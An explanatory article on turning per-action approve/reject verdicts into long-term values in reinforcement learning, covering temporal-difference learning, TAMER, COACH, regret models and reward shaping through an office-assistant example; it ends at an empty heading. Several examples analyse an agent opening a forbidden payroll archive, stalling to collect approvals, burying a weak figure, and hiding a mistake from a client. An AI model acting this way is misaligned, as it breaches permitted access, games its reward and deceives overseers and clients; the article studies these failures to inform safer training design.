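# Turning Approve-or-Reject Judgments of Single Actions Into Long-Term Values

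## Approvals, value functions and bootstrapping

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. Often a programmer writes the scoring rule in advance. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good rule, so an overseer watches the agent and scores it instead. The simplest score is a yes or no to the action the agent has just taken or proposed. A training method can apply that verdict only to the action judged, or it can also use the verdict to credit or blame earlier actions.

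Suppose an assistant prepares reports in an office. For each request, it collects figures, writes a draft and submits the draft. An overseer (a person, a group or another model) approves or rejects each action.

### The vocabulary

A *state* is the situation the agent has to act in, such as "request received, no figures yet". An *action* is what the agent does in that state. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training means changing the policy. A *reward* is a number the agent receives for an action.

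To use approvals as rewards, someone must assign a number to each verdict. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) had people train simulated agents with two keys, one worth +1 and the other −1. The same coding can be used for the assistant, with 0 when the overseer gives no verdict. In Knox and Stone's experiments, a second program used the key presses to train an approval model, which predicted the trainer's response to any action in any state. The agents used these predictions as their reward, rather than the key presses themselves.

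Rewarding single steps fits poorly with standard advice. Sutton and Barto (2018) warn in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. An overseer who approves individual captures is also rewarding a method, and maximizing the sum of those approvals may not lead to a win.

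That sum has a name, the *return*. Counted from step 1, it is

G₁ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count now. The return also has a recursive form, G₁ = r₁ + γG₂: the return from here is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step. Everything below rests on that identity.

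### How an approval at step 3 reaches step 1

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it keeps to its policy. Values inherit the recursive form of returns, and the result is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a) + γV(s′) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that state s′ follows. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might pick and the states that might follow.

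An agent rarely knows those probabilities, so it estimates values from experience. The simplest temporal-difference method does this with one small correction per step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which includes a reward the agent has now received. The step size α sets how much of that gap the update closes.

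Suppose the assistant always collects figures, drafts and submits, in that order. To follow a single verdict, suppose also that the overseer says nothing about the first two actions and approves the third. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, with every estimate starting at zero. Submitting ends the task, so the value of the final state stays at zero.

| After report number | V(request received) | V(figures collected) | V(draft ready) |
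|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Long run | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first report changes only the last estimate, from 0 to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. During the second, the assistant moves from "figures collected" to "draft ready", whose value is now 0.5, so the estimate for "figures collected" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. During the third, the estimate for the state in which the assistant starts collecting figures rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.101. That state now has a positive value even though the overseer has never commented on collecting figures. With enough reports, its value approaches 0.81, the approval at step 3 discounted twice.

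Sutton and Barto use *bootstrapping* to mean updating one estimate from another, or learning "a guess from a guess". They illustrate it with a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home. After 25 minutes, the commuter is stuck in traffic and expects the rest of the drive to take another 25. A temporal-difference learner would revise the original 30-minute estimate toward 50 without waiting to get home.

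A Monte Carlo method spreads rewards backwards without bootstrapping. It waits until the episode ends, then moves each estimate toward the return that followed. With the same settings, the first approved report would raise the value of "request received" straight to 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405. But some tasks never end, so the method would never update its estimates. Sutton and Barto add that on tasks involving chance, temporal-difference methods have usually learned faster in practice. For a fixed policy, with a table of values and a suitable step size, temporal-difference estimates provably converge to the correct values for the rewards given, even if the overseer gave the wrong rewards.

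Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has written about approval-directed agents, uses "bootstrapping" to mean a way of obtaining a better overseer. Approval-directed agents choose each action by the rating they expect an overseer to give it. In Christiano's bootstrapping, a person oversees a weak agent, then uses that agent's help to oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. This improves the verdicts themselves, whereas temporal-difference bootstrapping takes the verdicts as given and passes their effect to earlier steps. A training scheme could use both. Without further qualification, "bootstrapping" means the temporal-difference kind.

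### Choosing between actions

State values describe how things are going under a policy. To choose, the agent needs the value of each action. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action beats what the policy does on average in that state. When the later steps follow the best possible policy instead of the current one, the quantities carry a star, and the Bellman equation takes the form

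Q∗(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q∗(s′,a′)

The optimal advantage, Q∗ − V∗, is zero for the best action and negative for anything worse. Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q∗ by the same kind of correction as before, using the highest-valued action in the next state:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Suppose the assistant can now choose at step 1 between taking its figures from last month's summary and opening a restricted payroll archive to get exact ones. The overseer approves using the summary and rejects opening the archive. The summary turns out to be stale, so the overseer rejects the draft based on it and then the submission. If the assistant uses the exact figures instead, the overseer approves both the draft and the submission. Assume that the assistant has no choices after step 1.

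| First action | Verdicts at steps 1, 2, 3 | Q at γ = 0 | Q at γ = 0.5 | Q at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the summary | +1, −1, −1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.71 |
| Open the archive | −1, +1, +1 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.71 |

The preference reverses at a γ of about 0.62. At a γ of 0.9, the archive is the best action, with an optimal advantage of zero, and the summary's is −1.42. The verdicts are the same in every column.

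An agent that has learned these numbers does no planning when it acts. It looks up two values and takes the action with the larger one. Although this greedy choice can look short-sighted, Sutton and Barto point out that it is optimal over the long run, because Q∗ already includes the consequences of all later behavior.

### How far ahead the agent looks

At γ = 0 the return is just the next reward, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". Learning becomes much easier because the approval model is already the value function. As Knox and Stone observe, the agent only has to predict the trainer's verdict and take the action with the best prediction. Their earlier framework, TAMER, works this way. However, the trainer can convey a way of acting but not a goal, and so has to micromanage.

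When γ is near 1, the trainer can give less guidance. A reward of −1 for every step and 0 for reaching the goal is enough to tell the agent to get there quickly. An agent that maximizes this reward may find a route the trainer did not know, and can look for another if the usual one is blocked. In the office, the overseer could judge only finished reports and let the assistant work out which preparations lead to good ones.

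γ discounts rewards per step, so its effect over time depends on how long each step lasts. An approval ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone mention one system that learned from human reward with γ = 0.99 and steps of five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of an immediate one.

A far-sighted objective also changes what the agent can gain from. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on one-step training, compares this objective with a one-step version. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. The one-step version drops the second term, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. With that term, the agent can gain from an action that changes later verdicts or the states in which they are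 given. An assistant might gain by checking its figures early, or by burying a weak figure at step 1 so that the draft looks clean at step 2. Without the term, neither effect on the later verdict counts in favor of the earlier action.

### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

An *episodic* task breaks into separate runs. Each run ends in a terminal state, after which it yields no more reward, and the next run starts independently. A *continuing* task never ends, so its approvals could add up to infinity. To keep the sum finite, the agent normally discounts future rewards with γ below 1. A reward of 1 at every step forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9.

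The same office work can take either form. If each report is its own episode, the value of "request received" is 0.81, as above. If submitting one report leads straight to the next request, the value also includes what follows from that next request, and rises to about 2.99. Knox and Stone made this change in their experiments by sending the agent from the goal directly back to the start, so that rewards in one run could count toward actions in the previous run.

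The numbers assigned to approval and rejection also matter more when a task can end. Sutton and Barto ask their readers to prove that, in a continuing task, adding a constant to every reward raises all values equally and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. They then ask about episodic tasks, where adding a constant can change the ranking. Suppose a draft is finished, and the overseer would approve submitting it and reject another, pointless revision. With approval at +1, rejection at −1 and γ = 0.9, submitting now is worth 1, and revising once before submitting is worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. If 2 is added to every reward, approval counts 3 and rejection 1, so submitting now is worth 3 and revising once first is worth 1 + 2.7 = 3.7. The overseer's judgments are the same, but the assistant now does better by stalling, and revising forever would be worth 10. A loop that is worth more than finishing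 is called a *positive circuit*.

### Doing what the overseer would approve, or pursuing approval

Knox and Stone distinguish how well an agent maximizes its learning objective, which for the assistant is the discounted sum of approvals, from how well it performs the task the trainer had in mind. Many agents in their experiments excelled at the first and failed at the second. The central question for any method that propagates approvals is therefore whether the trained agent does what the overseer would approve, or accepts rejections now to get more approvals in the long term.

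The rewards alone cannot determine whether the assistant should open the payroll archive. The overseer rejected opening it, but at γ = 0.9 the assistant opens it anyway. Perhaps the overseer only thought the archive slow, and would gladly accept a slow start in exchange for an accurate report. In that case, propagation has corrected a hasty judgment. Or perhaps the archive is off limits, and the overseer approved the draft without knowing where its figures came from. In that case, the assistant has learned to commit a breach because two approvals follow it. In both cases the rewards are −1, +1 and +1, and the Bellman equation gives opening the archive a value of 0.71.

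## What a single approval tells the agent

In the payroll example, a rejection counted as −1 whether the overseer found the archive slow or off limits. A designer who wants to apply verdicts to earlier actions must first decide what each verdict measures. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, lists three ways to use a person's signal in reinforcement learning: add it to the reward, use it as the target for the value function, or add it to the value function. The last two treat the signal as a forecast of future rewards. Broekens warns against simply equating feedback with reward, because people mix comments on past actions with hints about what to do next.

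The readings diverge when an overseer's verdict changes. Suppose the office assistant can draft a report by pasting in the raw spreadsheet, writing a rough summary or writing a clear one. At first it usually pastes the spreadsheet. One day it writes a rough summary, and the overseer approves. Months later, when it usually writes clear summaries, it writes another rough one for the same kind of request, and the overseer rejects it.

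### A reward to add up, or a prediction to match

If approval is a reward, Q-learning can use the verdict f as the reward r in its update. As a one-step method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) leaves out the value of the next state and learns only the approval model, Ĥ. With a table of estimates, the update is

Ĥ(s,a) ← Ĥ(s,a) + α [ f − Ĥ(s,a) ]

Knox and Stone (2009) argue in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so each verdict is a complete judgment and the agent doesn't need to add up future verdicts. When actions come too fast for a person to judge one at a time, their TAMER framework divides a verdict among several actions, weighting each by the probability that the trainer was responding to it. This corrects for the trainer's reaction time but does not credit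 actions for later success.

This reading makes learning fast. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The other methods in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared five or fewer at that point. Some of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

If α = 0.5, every estimate starts at zero and whatever follows the draft is ignored, both rules rate the rough summary at 0.5 after the approval and then −0.25 after the rejection. Q-learning also passes the approval back to earlier actions, so collecting figures gains value because a rough draft was once approved. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as an agent improved and recommended a model that keeps updating. But that model still stores one number for the rough summary, with no record of how the assistant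 usually behaved at the time of each verdict.

### A comparison with the agent's usual behavior

An overseer may instead be judging whether the agent has improved. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The dog's behavior was scripted. In the first two episodes it crossed the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third episode every dog took the detour, and the experimenters compared the groups' ratings of the first step.

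| Dog's earlier behavior | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been worse before praised the step, while the other two groups criticized it. The first group differed reliably from the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage function is a good model of human feedback. Their study supports the broader claim that feedback depends on the agent's current policy, but people's responses did not match advantages exactly. Repeating a usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet the dog that did this received the harshest average response. People probably also compared its route with the best one.

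Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats the verdict as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy directly:

Δθ = α f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and ∇π(a|s) is the direction in which changing them makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(a|s) corrects for the agent trying some actions more often than others. The overseer replaces the learned value function that usually supplies the advantage.

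MacGlashan and colleagues use an argument with three actions to show that a middling action can earn praise when a poor agent takes it and criticism when a good agent does. Suppose the three drafts in the office example are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and the assistant's habits change as follows.

| Draft | Worth | Early probability | Early advantage | Later probability | Later advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
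| Raw spreadsheet | 0 | 0.8 | −0.15 | 0.02 | −0.93 |
| Rough summary | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1 | −0.43 |
| Clear summary | 1 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The overseer's change of verdict is now consistent, because the rough summary was better than usual at first and worse than usual later. Suppose also that the policy keeps a preference score for each kind of draft and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Under COACH, the early approval raises the score for rough summaries by 0.9α and lowers the scores for spreadsheets by 0.8α and clear summaries by 0.1α. The later rejection lowers the score for rough summaries by 0.9α and raises the scores for clear summaries by 0.88α and spreadsheets by 0.02α. The two changes to the rough summary score cancel, and together the verdicts lower the spreadsheet score by 0.78α and raise the clear summary score by the same amount.

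If a learning algorithm doesn't account for the agent's current policy, a reward can make the rewarded action less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one more reward for staying, it drove forward. That single reward was smaller than TAMER had learned to predict, so the predicted reward for staying fell below the one for driving. Under COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

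They also compared the algorithms in a small grid, where a simulated trainer supplied exact advantages. COACH learned best. TAMER never improved in 29% of its runs, and Q-learning was still doing badly after 100 episodes in 14% of its runs. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that Q-learning coped with advantage feedback in another grid.

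More recent evidence also points to shifting standards. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) compared people's scores for similar stretches of behavior in three games and found no clear match between behavior and score, though this pattern was weaker in Bowling. The paper attributes this to people first rewarding an agent for trying and later expecting results. Careless scoring could produce the same inconsistency, so the dog experiment, in which the experimenters controlled what people had seen, is better evidence.

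### A label on which action is right

A yes can also be evidence that an action is the correct one. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, take this view. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that the overseer knows the right action but that each label comes through correctly only with probability C. Starting from even odds, each yes multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each no divides them by the same amount. If Δ is the number of yeses minus the number of noes, the result is

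P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one approval gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94 and three give 0.985. An approval followed by a rejection gives 0.5, so the two verdicts on the rough summary leave the assistant with no more information than if the overseer had never commented. Advise cannot represent a raised standard, so it treats the disagreement as noise.

When only one action can be right, labels on the alternatives matter too. Each action then gets the weight C^Δ × (1 − C)^D, where D is the sum of Δ over the other actions, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. After a single yes for the rough summary, it has a probability of 2/3 and the other two drafts have 1/6 each. Advise multiplies these by the probabilities the agent has learned from its own experience of a separate reward. If experience gave the rough summary 0.2 and the other drafts 0.2 and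 0.6, one yes would raise the rough summary to 0.5. The part of the agent that learns from reward still handles long-term planning, and the labels are never added up over time.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured the gain over an unaided learner as a share of the maximum possible reward. When the teacher labeled every action correctly, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while turning the same labels into extra reward gained 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labeled half the actions, with 80% accuracy, Advise still did better in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but did worse in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). The teacher's idea of the right action never changed, so these experiments did not test the difficulty seen in the dog experiment.

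A system can use an approval first as a label and then as part of a reward. In *FRESH* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2020), people mark actions in video games as good or bad, and neural networks use the marks to predict the best action. When the agent's action matches a confident prediction, the agent receives a bonus of 1 on top of the game's own reward. The method scored about 180 in Bowling, compared with about 150 for a human expert.

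### Reward so far plus expected future reward

An overseer who watches part of a task may judge both what has happened and what seems likely to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model a person who chooses between two short stretches of behavior. Each stretch gets a score, the *bootstrapped return*:

score = r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁,a_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

The rewards r represent the person's goals. V is the person's estimate, possibly wrong, of what will follow the final state. The person chooses the first stretch with probability σ(score₁ − score₂), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the scores are equal. The learner adjusts r and V together to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

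The model applies to comparisons, and Marklund and Van Roy mention ratings of single stretches only as a possible extension. For one action, the score would be r(s,a) + V(s′). The verdicts on the rough summary make sense if the overseer was comparing it with a spreadsheet the first time and with a clear summary the second. Both comparisons fit one fixed ranking, but a yes or no does not record which alternative the overseer had in mind, so a learner would have to infer it from the assistant's habits.

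Separating r from V matters when the overseer is mistaken about the world. In a simulation, two artificial overseers were programmed with the goal of getting a robot to the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One was also programmed to assume, wrongly, that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, which would put every corner close to the goal. The two made different choices, yet the learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than most people would supply. Because the simulated overseers chose exactly as the model assumes, the experiment shows that goals can be recovered when the model holds, but it doesn't test whether people follow the model.

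Marklund and Van Roy also prove a general result under three assumptions: a reward function can express the person's preferences over endless futures, the person prefers one stretch to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after the first, and the starting point has no lasting effect in the imagined future. Under these assumptions, any r and V that fit all the choices contain a reward function with the right long-term preferences. A rival model, based on regret, requires the person's beliefs about the world to be correct.

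A learner that ignores V, the value the overseer assigns to the resulting state, can rank the rewards of two actions in the wrong order. Suppose action A earns a reward of 0 and leads to a state the overseer values at 1, while action B earns 0.5 and leads to a state valued at −1. Adding reward and state value gives A a score of 1 and B a score of −0.5, so the overseer usually prefers A. If such comparisons dominate the data, a learner that attributes every choice to reward alone will assign A a higher reward than B.

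### Judgments that already look ahead

Only the first of these readings leaves all the foresight to the agent. A TAMER trainer weighs long-term effects before responding, an advantage compares expected returns, and an overseer who labels an action right has presumably considered where it leads. In the bootstrapped return, the foresight is in V, so a learner can remove V, keep r and calculate future values from its own knowledge of the environment.

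If an overseer's judgment of an action already accounts for its future consequences, adding later judgments to it can count those consequences twice. Suppose the overseer who rejected the payroll archive had already considered that it would produce an accurate report, and rejected it anyway. The two later approvals then reflect benefits the overseer had already weighed. Q-learning with γ = 0.9 adds those benefits again, raising the action's value from −1 to 0.71.

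Crediting earlier actions with later verdicts does no harm in some cases. Shah and colleagues studied E-COACH, a variant of COACH that does this for every earlier action in an episode, discounting each verdict by time. When the verdicts are one-step rewards, this is essential, and TAMER did badly in their grid because it doesn't do it. When the verdicts are exact advantages, the later ones add nothing on average, because advantages average to zero over the actions a policy takes. In the drafting table, the later advantages sum to zero when weighted by their probabilities.

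Plain yes-or-no verdicts lose this protection because they keep only the sign of the advantage. If a better-than-usual draft scores +1 and a worse one scores −1, the early assistant averages −0.6 per draft and the later one 0.76. Spreading those verdicts back to earlier actions would favor actions that avoid drafting in the first period and actions that lead to more drafting in the second, even though the overseer has judged only the quality of the drafts.

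Labels of 1 for the right action and 0 for anything else are safe to add up if they keep coming whatever the agent does. As Shah and colleagues point out, an agent that always acts correctly collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and any mistake removes a term. But in the grid used by MacGlashan and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode, and so the labels stopped. When their simulated trainer gave +1 for each correct move and +5 for finishing, the Q-learning agent went around in circles to avoid reaching the goal.

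## When propagation cannot change the choice

The Q-learning agent went around in circles because it could keep earning points by doing so. Suppose instead that no action can earn more than 0, and that every state offers at least one action that earns exactly 0. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the greedy policy, which always takes an action with the highest immediate reward, is then the best long-term policy at any discount factor.

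The proof is short. Let the highest reward available in every state be 0.

1. No reward is above 0, so no discounted sum of rewards is above 0 either. Therefore V∗(s) ≤ 0 in every state.
2. Every state has an action with a reward of 0. A policy that always takes such an action has a return of 0, so V∗(s) ≥ 0.
3. It follows that V∗(s) = 0 in every state.
4. In the Bellman equation, Q∗(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V∗(s′), the last term is now 0. Therefore Q∗(s,a) = r(s,a).
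5. The action with the highest long-term value is the action with the highest immediate reward.

Once the estimates have converged, the best value that bootstrapping can pass back from any state is 0. The discount factor multiplies this value, so its size makes no difference.

### Approval at 0, rejection at −1

A designer can apply this result to yes-or-no verdicts by scoring an approval as 0 and a rejection as −1. If every state the agent can reach offers an approved action, approved actions have a long-term value of 0 and rejected ones have a long-term value of −1. The agent's best policy therefore takes only approved actions, however far ahead it looks.

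The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. If the agent can reach a state only through a rejected action, the overseer can reject every action in that state without changing the agent's choice, because those rejections only lower the value of an action that was already worth −1. The agent keeps to approved actions as long as those actions have no chance of leading to a state where the overseer would reject everything.

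This scoring also removes the office assistant's incentive to stall with pointless revisions, because each one now costs 1 and brings nothing in return.

However, the assistant now gains nothing from looking ahead. If the overseer would approve both submitting a report and checking it again, both actions are worth 0, and the assistant could keep checking forever without penalty. An agent with γ = 0.99 has no more reason than a myopic agent to prefer one approved action to another. The overseer must therefore do any planning, by rejecting actions that would lead to bad outcomes.

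### An approved action that leads to a dead end

Suppose the overseer approves action A and rejects action B. After A, the agent faces three steps in a row at which the overseer rejects everything it can do. After B, the agent meets no more rejections. The value of A is then

0 − γ − γ² − γ³

and the value of B is −1.

| γ | Value of A (approved) | Value of B (rejected) | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
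| 0 | 0 | −1 | A |
| 0.5 | −0.875 | −1 | A |
| 0.9 | −2.439 | −1 | B |
| 0.99 | −2.940 | −1 | B |

The switch happens at γ ≈ 0.544, where γ + γ² + γ³ = 1. With only two unavoidable rejections after A, it happens at γ ≈ 0.618. With only one, B never has the higher value, because a single later rejection cannot lower the value more than an immediate one.

A longer dead end lowers the switching point, but never below 0.5. Even if every later action were rejected, an approved action would be worth −γ/(1 − γ), which is above −1 whenever γ is below 0.5, while a rejected action is worth at most −1. So with this scoring, an agent with γ below 0.5 prefers any approved action to any rejected one, whether or not the theorem's condition holds. But this guarantee requires the agent to give up most of its foresight, since even at γ = 0.5 an approved action two steps away has only a quarter of the weight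 of an immediate one.

Whether B is the right choice depends on why the overseer approved A. Suppose a client asks the assistant for a cost breakdown by noon. Accepting is A, which the overseer approves because clients like quick answers. But the figures will not arrive until evening, so the assistant will miss the deadline, send an incomplete table and then a correction. The overseer rejects all three. Declining is B, which the overseer rejects as unhelpful. An overseer who had known about the late figures would have wanted the assistant to decline, and at γ = 0.9 the assistant does.

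Now suppose that the assistant finds a mistake in a report it has already sent. Action A is to tell the client, which the overseer approves. The assistant then has to write an apology, an explanation and a follow-up, and the overseer rejects each for clumsy wording that the assistant cannot improve. Action B is to hide the mistake. The overseer rejects this as dishonest, and nobody raises the matter again. At γ = 0.9, the assistant hides the mistake.

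The verdicts are identical in the two cases, so no choice of γ above the switching point gets both right. The cases differ in how the overseer would react to seeing the whole sequence in advance. An overseer who learned that the figures would be late would no longer approve of accepting, but one who learned that the apology would be clumsy would still want the assistant to tell the client. A designer could therefore look for states where propagation overturns a verdict, show the overseer what comes next and ask again.

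### One grave act against two trivial ones

The assistant hides the mistake because a yes-or-no signal gives every rejection the same weight. Dishonesty and an awkward sentence each score −1. If telling the client led to only two clumsy messages, it would be worth −0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71, and hiding the mistake would still have the higher value, at −1.

Graded rejections change this. If a clumsy message scores −0.1 and hiding the mistake scores −10, telling the client and then sending two clumsy messages is worth −0.171, against −10 for hiding the mistake. Even if the clumsy messages never ended, telling the client would be worse than hiding the mistake only if γ were above about 0.99. The theorem still applies, because it requires the best available action to score 0 but allows the others any score below that.

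Designers often use two buttons anyway. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), binary critique is popular because people with no expertise can give it by clicking "+" or "−". Asking people to compare two behaviors does not solve the problem either, because comparisons do not record precisely how strong a preference is (Casper, Davies and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Numerical ratings can express more, but people calibrate them poorly and different raters use them inconsistently.

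Some evidence suggests that the extra detail is worth having. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) let people indicate how much they preferred one of two robot behaviors, rather than just choosing one. This improved learning significantly in simulations and in a user study, although participants found plain choices slightly easier. The office example would not need fine calibration, because the overseer only has to mark dishonesty as much worse than clumsiness.

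### Judging against the best available action

The dead end violated the theorem's condition because the overseer judged every action by a fixed standard, and in some states no action met it. If the overseer instead approved the best action available in each state, however poor, every state would have an approved action.

The *regret* model of preferences assumes that people judge in this relative way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, for people who compare two short stretches of behavior, called segments. The regret of a step is how much expected return the agent loses by taking that action instead of the best one:

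regret(s,a) = V∗(s) − Q∗(s,a) = −A∗(s,a)

The regret of a segment is the sum of the regrets of its steps. A person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 with probability σ(regret₂ − regret₁), where σ is the same rising curve as in Marklund and Van Roy's model. The usual alternative, the *partial return* model, replaces negative regret with the sum of rewards inside the segment.

The partial return and regret models disagree even in simple cases. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One segment shows two steps toward the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts no preference. Their regrets are 0 and 4, because each step away wastes one move and requires another to undo it.

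To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues (2022) taught participants to drive a delivery van around a grid, with payoffs in dollars, and then asked them to compare segments. After the researchers removed participants who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. Regret fits better, but it leaves much of the variation in people's choices unexplained. Because the van always moved as directed, the data cannot show whether people would forgive a good decision that had an unlucky result, as the regret model assumes.

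In the dead-end example, regret counts the dead end only once, at the choice of A. If the true values of A and B are −2.439 and −1, their optimal advantages are −1.439 and 0. The three forced steps each score 0 because the agent has no better action available. But this works only if the overseer foresees the dead end when judging A. An overseer who misses it approves A and then approves the least bad action at each later step. The agent therefore never receives a rejection to propagate, and the assistant keeps accepting noon deadlines it cannot meet.

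In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) raise the related objection that people may not know the optimal policy, in which case they cannot meaningfully estimate regret. Their own model only requires people to predict roughly how well the policy they are watching will do next. An overseer who has seen the assistant miss several noon deadlines could make that prediction without knowing what the best assistant would do.

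Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, likewise measure regret using the behavior that produced the reasoning. They compare the best achievable value, V∗, with the value of a step when the model continues as it normally would. They argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue, so an optimistic evaluator and a pessimistic one can rank the same two steps in opposite orders. An approval of A may therefore reflect the overseer's optimism more than A itself.

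Training can bring people's judgments closer to the regret model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) got close agreement with the model by showing people the regret of each segment, though this requires already knowing the true reward. Teaching people to judge by regret also worked well. But in a follow-up where people had to apply their training to a new task, they failed to conform to one of the models the researchers taught. The researchers suggest that the procedure may have been too tiring.

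### Using advantage as a reward

Many systems learn a reward function from people's comparisons by assuming that people compare segments by their total reward. If people compare regrets instead, the same calculation estimates the optimal advantage, A∗, which the system then treats as a reward and propagates. Knox and colleagues (2024) studied how much damage this mistake does.

Propagation does not change the final policy when the rewards are an exact A∗. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0 by definition, so the theorem applies. The ranking of actions stays the same, whether it is good or bad. In the payroll example, an agent that receives the optimal advantages for γ = 0.9 as rewards will open the archive at every γ, even at γ = 0.

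The same conclusion follows from an older result on *shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that extra rewards of one particular form leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over two steps from s₀, the additions come to

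[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

Over a run, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and a final term, which fades with discounting or is 0 if the task ends in a state with zero potential. Every action available in s₀ therefore loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of addition to the reward can make the agent's policy worse in some environments.

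If the potential of each state is its optimal value V∗(s), the shaped reward is, on average over next states,

r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V∗(s′) − V∗(s) = Q∗(s,a) − V∗(s) = A∗(s,a)

The optimal advantage is thus the original reward shaped with the best possible potential. The immediate reward now contains all the information about later consequences, so nothing remains to propagate.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) gives another way to see why shaping is safe. It compares two Q-learning agents with the same experience. One receives the shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. Both make identical updates, and they also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. Shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the agent's initial Q-values, and does not change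 its goal. A fixed bonus for each approved action generally lacks this property, because the bonuses do not cancel when the agent goes around a loop.

### What happens when the estimates are wrong

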